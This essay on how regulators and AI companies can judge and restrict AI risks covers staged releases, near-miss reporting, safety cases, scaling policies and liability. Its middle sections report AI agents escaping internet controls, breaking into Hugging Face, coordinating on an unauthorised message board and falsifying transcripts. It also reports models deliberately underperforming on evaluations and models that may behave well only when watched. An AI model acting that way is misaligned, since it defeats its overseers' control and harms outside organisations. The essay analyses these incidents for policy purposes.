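Trade law offers a precedent for acting on this kind of injury. The United States can restrict imports when they are a "substantial cause" of serious injury, or the threat of it, to a domestic industry. Officials judge the injury from figures on sales, profits and employment, so no worker has to prove why she lost her job. The restriction can last at most eight years, because its purpose is to give the industry time to adjust. A substantial cause must be at least as important as any other cause, and nobody could show today that AI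 meets that test for youth hiring.

The weakness of this precedent is that import restrictions often protect existing firms at everyone else's expense. A limit on AI in customer service would do the same, and it would be hard to enforce when the same model also writes code and answers medical questions. Wage insurance, subsidies for training new recruits or a tax on the gains would help the people who lose out without stopping anyone from using the product. These measures would also do less damage if AI turned out not to have caused the shift in employment. Governments should therefore measure such shifts and compensate the people they harm, but the shifts are a poor reason to take a model off the market.

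### Evidence that could justify acting sooner

Regulators can require companies to release products in ways that produce better evidence, instead of waiting for proof of deaths or acting on a guess.

The simplest method is a staged release with a comparison group. Facebook did this unintentionally when it opened at different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared student health surveys from before and after Facebook arrived at each college, and found that it had worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job would. They published this in 2022, when Facebook already had billions of users. A regulator that had required the comparison in advance could have had an answer within a few years of the launch.

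AI developers could choose at random which users or regions receive a new version first. It is too late to do this for chatbots as a whole, because so many people already use them, but it can still be done for each major new feature. A company could give half of its users a chatbot with a warmer personality or a longer memory and delay the change for the rest. Companies already run such experiments to see which version people use more, so a regulator could require them to measure loneliness and sleep as well.

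In a staged release, people in the comparison group may switch to a rival chatbot, which would hide part of the effect. AI can also affect people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer has bought a chatbot. To measure effects on employment, researchers would therefore have to compare whole regions or firms, which gives them far fewer independent comparisons than assigning individuals would.

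Some injuries would still be too rare to count, so researchers would have to use surrogate measures, which are more common events that are supposed to predict the injury. If 5% of people have serious suicidal thoughts in a year, a trial could detect a 2% rise in that rate with about 745,000 people in each group instead of 440 million. Testers can also measure the chatbot's answers directly. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Such tests are quick and cheap, and a regulator could act on a bad result before anybody died.

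A surrogate may be misleading. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large trial, 63 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of almost equal size. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot's score on test conversations predicts how many of its users die. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of safety, though a low one would be a good reason to require a repair.

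Regulators also need access to data. Developers know who uses their products and how much, while hospitals and death registers record what happens to people, and somebody has to link the two. Many users would object to having their conversations linked to their medical records, so a regulator should probably begin with only the hours of use. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers demand data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to the public.

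More data reduces errors due to chance but does not correct an unfair comparison. Suppose that 12% of a chatbot's users are lonely, compared with 10% of non-users, and that lonely people are three times as likely to die by suicide. The suicide rate among users would be 3.3% higher even if the chatbot had no effect. That is more than the 2% effect in the original illustration, so even a database of a billion people could give a precise but wrong estimate of the chatbot's effect. Random assignment avoids this problem, so a staged release provides better evidence than a much larger set of ordinary records.

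Finally, regulators would want to check the data as it arrives, a practice called sequential monitoring. This can reveal a danger early, but each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of raising at least one false alarm if analysts check the data five times, and about 25% if they check twenty times. Testing many outcomes also makes false alarms more likely. If a chatbot affects none of twenty unrelated outcomes, and each is tested at the 5% rate, the chance that at least one will appear significant is 64%.

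Statisticians can prevent this by demanding stronger evidence at each check. With twenty outcomes, for instance, they might accept only results with a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. A trial then needs nearly twice as many people to have the same chance of detecting a real effect, and a trial that stays the same size will miss more harms. A regulator can reduce this problem by naming a few important outcomes before the release, which also stops a company or its critics from searching the results for one they like.

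American vaccine regulators have used this approach successfully. The Vaccine Safety Datalink connects vaccination and medical records from several large healthcare organisations, and its analysts check new vaccines for selected side effects as the data come in. They found that one-year-olds who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had more seizures caused by fever than those who received two separate injections. There was about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses, too few for a family doctor to notice. In 2008, while the research was still under way, the government's advisers stopped preferring the combined vaccine to the separate injections but left it available.

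## Harm that arrives suddenly

Vaccine regulators could measure the risk of seizures because some children had them during the research. With sudden harm, there may be nothing to count until the disaster happens. A clean record is still evidence of safety, but it rules out less risk than people tend to assume.

### What a clean record can exclude

Suppose a developer has put an AI agent to work *n* times without a disaster, and each deployment carries the same unknown chance *p* of causing one. The chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that still fits the record reasonably well, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

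(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

When an agent has caused no disasters, statisticians can estimate the upper limit on its risk per deployment by dividing three by the number of deployments. This is called the rule of three, and it gives a limit with about 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean deployments, the limit is 0.3%. An agent that caused a disaster in 0.3% of its deployments would still get through 1,000 of them without one about one time in 20, so the developer cannot rule out a risk that high. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean deployments. The same rule gives the 300 million crash-free miles that a driverless car company would need.

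Even 30,000 clean deployments may not be very reassuring. If companies then deployed the agent 100,000 times a year, a risk just below 1 in 10,000 would mean nearly ten disasters a year.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is rarely true of AI. A new model may be able to do something its predecessor could not, such as break out of a test environment. Nobody can learn from the older model's record how the new one will use that ability.

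New users can change the risk even if the model stays the same. If one user in 100,000 wants to build a weapon, a group of 30,000 has a 74% chance of including no such person. A lack of harm in that group is therefore poor evidence of what such a person could do with the model. This matters whenever a company tries a model on trusted customers before selling it to everyone.

Deployments must also be independent, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses. If all of them would fail in the same unusual situation, 1,000 deployments that never encountered it provide no more evidence about that risk than one does.

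Finally, everyone would notice a catastrophe, but the smaller failures that come before it may go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for outside researchers. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Before July, the company's record had looked better than it was because nobody had searched the transcripts properly.

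If people notice only one failure in ten, 30,000 apparently clean deployments exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000.

### Tests and safety arguments

Testers can find out whether a model is able to do something dangerous without waiting for anyone to misuse it. A model that completes a difficult attack in a test can probably do it elsewhere, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model is incapable, since the testers may not have given it the right tools or enough time.

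Tests also become less useful as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR could not use these tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

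A model might also score low on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when the company's researchers pushed its GPT-6 Astra model to hide its abilities, the model could underperform without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had told the model to evade detection, so this does not show that it would do so without being told to, but it does make a low score harder to trust.

A developer can combine such tests with other evidence in a safety argument, often called a safety case. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator must explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are good enough, and the regulator can reject the explanation.

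In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called the report the first document resembling a safety case that an AI developer had produced for a model.

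Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's precautions would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misbehaviour.

An argument that rests on several claims is stronger than any single test if the claims are independent, because one can hold when another fails. But a model that could tell when people were watching might behave well both in tests and under monitoring, which would undermine several claims at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

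### How nuclear regulators use near misses

A near miss is often better evidence than a test, because it happens under real conditions. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor suffered no serious damage because it had been running at only 9% of full power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of errors melted about half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

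The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979 to find and rank such warnings. Plant operators report failures, and NRC staff discard those that clearly did not matter, such as the failure of one part whose backup still worked. For each remaining event, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance, given what failed, that everything else needed for a meltdown would also have failed.

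Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's electricity and one of its two backup generators breaks down. The other generator works and nobody is hurt. But that generator fails 1% of the time, and if it did, the crew would have a 5% chance of not restoring power before the core overheated. The conditional probability of core damage is therefore 0.01 × 0.05, so about one in 2,000 such events would damage the core.

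The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2024 it received 165 event reports and discarded 141 after a first look, leaving 24 for analysis (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the accident precursor programme assessed 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a meltdown probability above one in a million, 26 were above one in a thousand, and three were above one in ten. If each event had the lowest probability in its range, the total would be about 0.36 expected meltdowns, and the three worst events would account for more than 80% of it. A regulator could therefore review thousands of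 minor faults and still miss most of the risk by overlooking a few serious ones.

The method has limits even for reactors. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme mainly estimates risk across all American plants, not at each one. When NRC staff reviewed events from 1982 and 1983, the commission warned that later changes in plant design and operation might have made some of them much less likely, or even impossible. The calculation's accuracy also depends on how completely engineers have listed the ways a plant can fail. Multiplying probabilities underestimates the risk if one cause, such as a flood, could disable both generators.

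All of these problems are worse for AI. Reactors run for decades, while developers replace their models every few months. Engineers know roughly how often a generator fails to start, but nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards around an AI agent. An agent may also search for a way around the other safety systems, which a generator does not do. For now, developers could rank near misses by how many safeguards failed and how much damage the next failure would have allowed, but a precise probability would be mostly guesswork.

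### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had a series of near misses in the two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 July agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. They copied private code and some internal data. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the company was already selling a version of it.

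Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating strange activity on its computers, OpenAI first found evidence that the attacker was its own agents.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than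 to steal the answers.

The motive is partly reassuring, since the agents weren't trying to do as much damage as possible. But they caused a serious intrusion while pursuing a trivial goal, and many joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for any system of reporting near misses because it depends on accurate records.

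The investigation concentrated on the week of the attack and left out the earlier incidents in training and the later ones on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the researchers could not run the experimental model themselves. They also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. One reader, commenting on a forum post about the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and that nobody should call the work independent. METR stated that, apart from the removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The findings about the attack are therefore fairly reliable, but they show little about how often such behaviour occurs.

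The warnings had begun in May, when agents in training tried to get around the block on internet access. By 26 May some had succeeded. An internal team noticed some of this activity. OpenAI later found that agents had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts that month, though it has no evidence of a link to the July attack.

On 27 June, a security alert led staff to unauthorised activity in a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents got onto the internet again the next day. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

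The table shows when an authority that knew everything OpenAI could have known might have met each standard.

| What the authority must show | Best evidence | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm cannot be ruled out | Agents had reached the internet without permission | 26 May |
| A reasonable person would expect danger | Agents had taken control of an internal system during a hacking test | 5 July |
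| An attack on an outsider is likely | OpenAI restarted the tests after two earlier failures of its controls | 7 July |
| Harm has occurred | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | 11 July, but provable only from 20 July |

The third date is debatable. Agents had beaten the controls twice, so a third escape was likely, but most people would not have predicted a large coordinated attack on another company, even if it seems more predictable in hindsight. Still, pausing one test for a few weeks would have been a small burden, so a modest chance of an attack should have been enough to justify it.

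Even the last row depends on how the law defines harm. If the definition covers only deaths, injuries or enormous financial losses, the break-in was a near miss even after it happened.

The biggest obstacle was that no authority knew any of this in time. Those in charge of incident response at OpenAI had not understood the significance of the message board in early July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. A law with a very low threshold would not have helped unless it also required OpenAI to look for such incidents and report them.

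There was evidence of a wider problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had assessed the danger of agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented dozens of incidents. In July METR urged developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. This would resemble the first half of the nuclear programme, but would not involve calculating probabilities.

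Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen escapes similar to OpenAI's in their own testing, and that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate in September that it is critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

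OpenAI imposed the first restrictions itself. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and had ended all training and use of the experimental model by 25 July. Florida and California went to court after OpenAI had shut down the model most responsible.

### How companies restrict their own models

The largest developers have written policies on when to add safeguards or hold a model back. Most of these policies depend on what a model can do, so a company can act before anyone is hurt.

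In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards made it harder to misuse the model for catastrophic harm or to steal its weights. Anthropic explained that its policy required them for any model that had reached a danger threshold, and also for any model that the company had not yet determined was "sufficiently far below" that threshold. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

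Anthropic imposed a stronger restriction in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Those organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. This protected the public for a while, but a clean record among selected customers could not show how safe the model would be in general use. Anthropic therefore had to rely mainly on tests of its safeguards as evidence for the wider release of Fable in June.

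OpenAI used almost the same wording as Anthropic in August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

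On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release. The company was also delaying its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development for safety reasons before, and that its policy had committed it to a pause once a model reached the Critical level.

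OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, the first to receive that rating. The rating led to a delay and stronger safeguards rather than a ban, and OpenAI released the model two days after the confirmation. The whole process took less than four weeks.

Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The experimental model that led the attack never received a Critical rating, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical. So a threshold based on ability missed the model that did the damage, which had found its own way into a well-protected company. OpenAI's rating system may not have covered experimental models well enough, or the company may not have tested this one enough. In either case, a near miss in June was a better warning than the ratings.

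The policies keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By February 2026, its main text began with recommendations for the whole industry, including thresholds that would call for stronger protections. Recommendations are easier to abandon than commitments, but Anthropic's argument for them is reasonable, because a company that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful one.

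OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework now that models are reaching its highest thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework also uses thresholds of ability, with tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one.

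### A restriction with no end

Critics of the cannot-rule-out standard object that it would justify restrictions indefinitely. Under the rule of three, a longer record without harm lowers the upper limit on the risk but never brings it to zero. Tests don't solve the problem, because each new model is usually more capable than the last and harder to test. If Anthropic could not show in 2025 that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, it is unlikely to show this for a much stronger model.

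This objection is nearly decisive against a ban, because a regulator could keep a useful product off the market forever without learning anything new. The European judges in the *Pfizer* case rejected action on purely hypothetical risks for much the same reason.

The objection is weaker when the standard leads only to safeguards. People accept seat belts even though the case for them never expires. Permanent safeguards do have drawbacks, such as when Fable's new filters blocked ordinary biology questions, but a company can reduce them by making its filters more accurate. Further tests also ended OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra after only 25 days, but they did so by showing that the model was dangerous, which is much easier than showing that a model is safe.

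A company or legislature could also state in advance how small a risk it wants to exclude and what evidence would count. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per deployment is demanding, but a developer can work out whether it has met it, which it can't do with a standard like "cannot be ruled out". The number would still be of little use for a danger like a new biological weapon, where nobody can run 30,000 comparable trials. The developer would have to rely on a safety argument that outsiders had examined.

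### When the company judges itself

A company that writes its own threshold can decide that its models have not crossed it, or change it. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI is rewriting its policy just as its models reach the top level. These changes may have good technical reasons, since the original thresholds were guesses about systems that did not yet exist. But a company has an incentive to find such reasons when a threshold could delay its best product.

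In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

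This criticism is serious, even though they agree with the conclusion. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. The criticism also weakens Anthropic's reason for not following OpenAI in pausing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

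A second review, in November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two seemed plausible.

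That difference in the estimate is small, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether the threshold has been met. The private version expresses doubt about whether it has, and under a cannot-rule-out standard that doubt would be enough to require action.

Companies sometimes decide against their own commercial interests. OpenAI paused training at considerable cost, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when it could have sold it widely. Companies can also act faster than a government because they see the test results first. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them. But outsiders can confirm only the cautious decisions that a company reveals, and they may never hear about the times it decided to carry on.

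Outside reviewers help, but only as much as the company lets them. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed any part of it, but did neither. It was less open in November, when it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is sensible if faster AI development is itself the danger. But drug companies must show their evidence to the FDA even though they have trade secrets too.

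## How to choose between the standards

Companies and governments must both decide how much danger justifies a restriction. The simplest rule compares the cost of the restriction with the harm it would prevent on average. Let *p* be the chance of the harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss the restriction would prevent, and *C* the restriction's cost, including any benefits people would lose.

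Without the restriction, the expected loss is pL. With it, society pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the total:

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

This simplifies to p × L × r > C, so the threshold probability is:

p = C / (rL)

The American judge Learned Hand used a similar comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been careless.

Suppose new safeguards for an AI model would cost $50 million and prevent half of the harm. If the harm would be $1 billion, the threshold probability of harm is $50 million divided by $500 million, or 10%. If the harm would be $100 billion, the threshold is 0.1%.

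### Why no single threshold fits

A single probability threshold written into law will be right for only one ratio of cost to preventable harm. Suppose "likely" means a chance above 50% and the safeguards cost $100 million. That threshold is right if the harm they would prevent is $200 million. If the harm is $100 billion, a 0.1% chance is enough to justify acting, but the regulator would have to wait until the risk was 500 times higher. A cannot-rule-out standard sets the threshold at zero, which makes sense only if the safeguards are free or the loss is infinite. The judges in *Ethyl* avoided this problem by considering severity as well as probability.

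The threshold also depends on how much of the harm the measure would prevent. When the government took Anthropic's Fable offline, Anthropic replied that other models could find the same software flaws. If so, blocking one model might prevent 5% of the harm instead of half, and the threshold for a $100 billion harm would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

The same danger can therefore have very different thresholds for different measures, so whether it justifies a restriction depends on which restriction is proposed. In the earlier illustration, a chatbot with 1.2 billion users might cause 2,200 suicides a year. At $10 million a death, a little less than American agencies typically use, the loss would be $22 billion. A redesign that cost $50 million and prevented half of the deaths would be worthwhile if the chance that the chatbot causes these deaths were above about 0.5%. Withdrawing the chatbot would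 prevent all the deaths, but if each user valued it at $10 a year, withdrawal would cost $12 billion and the threshold would be about 55%.

### Where the formula breaks

When *p* is unknown, the regulator can still use the formula by calculating the threshold first and then asking whether the true probability could plausibly be lower. Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack range from 0.01% to 5%. They will disagree about a measure with a threshold of 0.1%. But a $2 million measure that would prevent half of the damage has a threshold of 0.004%, so even the most sceptical expert should accept it.

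Some losses are hard to value in money. Kaminski warns that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify, and that it can make policy decisions look technical. If a chatbot makes 12 million people lonelier, an analyst could value the loss at $100 per person a year, which adds $1.2 billion a year to the harm, or leave loneliness out. That choice could decide the case, and expertise in statistics gives the analyst no special authority to make it.

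The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. A product would pass if it gave 100 million people a dollar each and did $90 million of damage to one small town. Kaminski notes that risk regulation usually does not compensate the people it fails to protect, so the town would need some other remedy. A company applying the formula to its own product will count its own costs in full, but has much less reason to count losses it will never have to pay for.

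### The value of waiting

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator decides only once. In practice it can often act now and revise its decision later, which makes information valuable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes "quasi-option value" as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, something irreversible and a chance to learn.

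This two-year example is loosely based on a model by the economist Joshua Gans in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). An AI product brings $100 million in benefits a year. There is a 40% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does $300 million in damage a year. On average it loses $20 million a year (100 − 0.4 × 300 = −20), so a regulator that could decide only once would ban it.

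Now suppose a year of use would reveal whether the product is harmful. If the company can withdraw it, the regulator can allow it for the first year at an expected loss of $20 million. There is a 60% chance that the product is harmless and stays in use for a second year, which adds an expected $60 million. The expected gain over the two years is $40 million, so waiting before restricting the product is better than banning it. If nobody can undo the release, a harmful product stays in use, and the expected loss is $20 million in each year.

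The table also includes two other possibilities: tests that reveal the danger within a year without any release, and a release to only a tenth of the users in the first year.

| What reveals the danger, and whether the company can withdraw the product | Allow it now | Hold it back for a year | Start with a tenth of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only; can withdraw | +$40 million | 0 | +$58 million |
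| Use only; cannot withdraw | −$40 million | 0 | +$50 million |
| Tests; can withdraw | +$40 million | +$60 million | +$58 million |
| Tests; cannot withdraw | −$40 million | +$60 million | +$50 million |

Holding the product back is useless if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If tests can reveal the danger, holding it back is the best choice in this example, though partly because the product loses money on average in its first year. If the chance of harm were 20% instead of 40%, and the company could withdraw the product, allowing it at once would be better. The product would then gain an average of $120 million over two years, compared with $80 million if the regulator held it back.

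Economists disagree about AI largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns of its risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, and concludes that adoption should be gradual. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans shows that the case for delay weakens or reverses when only real use reveals the harm, especially if people can stop using the technology.

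Both assumptions hold for some AI risks. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Restrictions can also do permanent damage, because a start-up that runs out of money during a six-month suspension will not return when the suspension ends.

The last column of the table, which looks best overall, assumes that a tenth of the users would reveal as much about the harm as all of them would. Gans's model assumes, more realistically, that a smaller release reveals less. Even a full release might not reveal a small, diffuse harm within a year, or a sudden harm before it happens. For sudden harm, holding the product back gives the regulator time to learn from tests and near misses.

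*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, the regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology and sets each new cap according to the evidence so far. The paper proves that no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result when the company may know more than the regulator and cares too little about the harm. This is because a company with worrying private information may choose to stay below the cap, and its caution never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own plan would. Among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

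This is a good argument for interim limits that a regulator can revise, but it doesn't show how strict they should be. That still depends on the regulator's estimate of the danger. The limits also require a measure of scale, and the number of users is not always a good one. The experimental model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so a cap on users would not have stopped it.

### Liability after harm or regulation before it

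Legislators could also leave companies free to act and make them pay for any damage. In theory, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that is worth the cost, and no regulator has to estimate anything. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether this works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it would be sued, and which system costs less to run.

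AI developers usually know more about their products than officials do, which favours liability. But a developer learns about a diffuse harm only if it runs the right experiment, and fear of lawsuits gives it a reason not to. The developer's advantage is larger with sudden harm, since it sees the tests and near misses first. Even then, the advantage can be limited. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that received reports from every developer might notice a pattern that each of them had missed.

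A developer's ability to pay matters most when harm is sudden. As critics of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 argued, a company has little financial reason to prevent damage it could never pay for. Diffuse harm can be as large in total, but it builds up over years, so a big developer could probably pay for much of it as it occurred.

It almost certainly would not have to, however, because victims of diffuse harm can't show that they are victims, as in the suicide illustration. The victims of a sudden disaster are obvious, but they may struggle to identify the model that caused it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what the model did, but a criminal who downloads a model can delete its records.

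The best argument for liability in ordinary cases is that it costs less to run. Courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must check safe products as well as dangerous ones. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so supervising them is cheap compared with the damage a disaster could do. Examining every small change to every chatbot for diffuse harm would cost far more, though millions of lawsuits would also be expensive.

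Liability is therefore a poor main defence against either kind of harm. Shavell's 1983 working paper of the same title similarly concluded that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained. Liability suits the blood-thinner chatbot much better. If its bad advice caused ten serious bleeds a year, the injured patients would be identifiable and have transcripts of the advice, and the company could probably afford to compensate them.

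The two systems can also work together. Shavell (1983) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally better than relying on one, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying for harm. A regulator could require basic precautions, and the threat of lawsuits would give companies a reason to go further when they know of a danger the rules don't cover.

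The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes, so companies facing unpredictable lawsuits may avoid useful activities. Safety standards set in advance can encourage innovation if complying with them reduces or removes a company's liability. Reducing liability this way is reasonable when the standard is good, but it would be a bad idea under a law like California's SB 53. Developers write most of their own commitments under that law, so a company could protect itself from lawsuits by making a weak promise.

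### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The formula does not settle what kind of evidence should count, and AI researchers have argued about this since the fight over SB 1047. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The best argument for this is that costly measures have high thresholds and are hard to reverse. Legislators who misunderstand a risk may also make matters worse, much as replacing lead in gasoline led to polluted wells.

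Their phrase leaves open whether the evidence must show that harm is probable or only that the risk is real and large enough to justify the measure. Only the second reading would let a government spend $50 million to halve a well-established 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, which would prevent $500 million of expected damage. The second reading is much easier to defend, because it separates how strong the evidence must be from how probable the harm must be.

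Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. Companies hold much of that evidence and often have reasons not to disclose it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents may help someone sue them.

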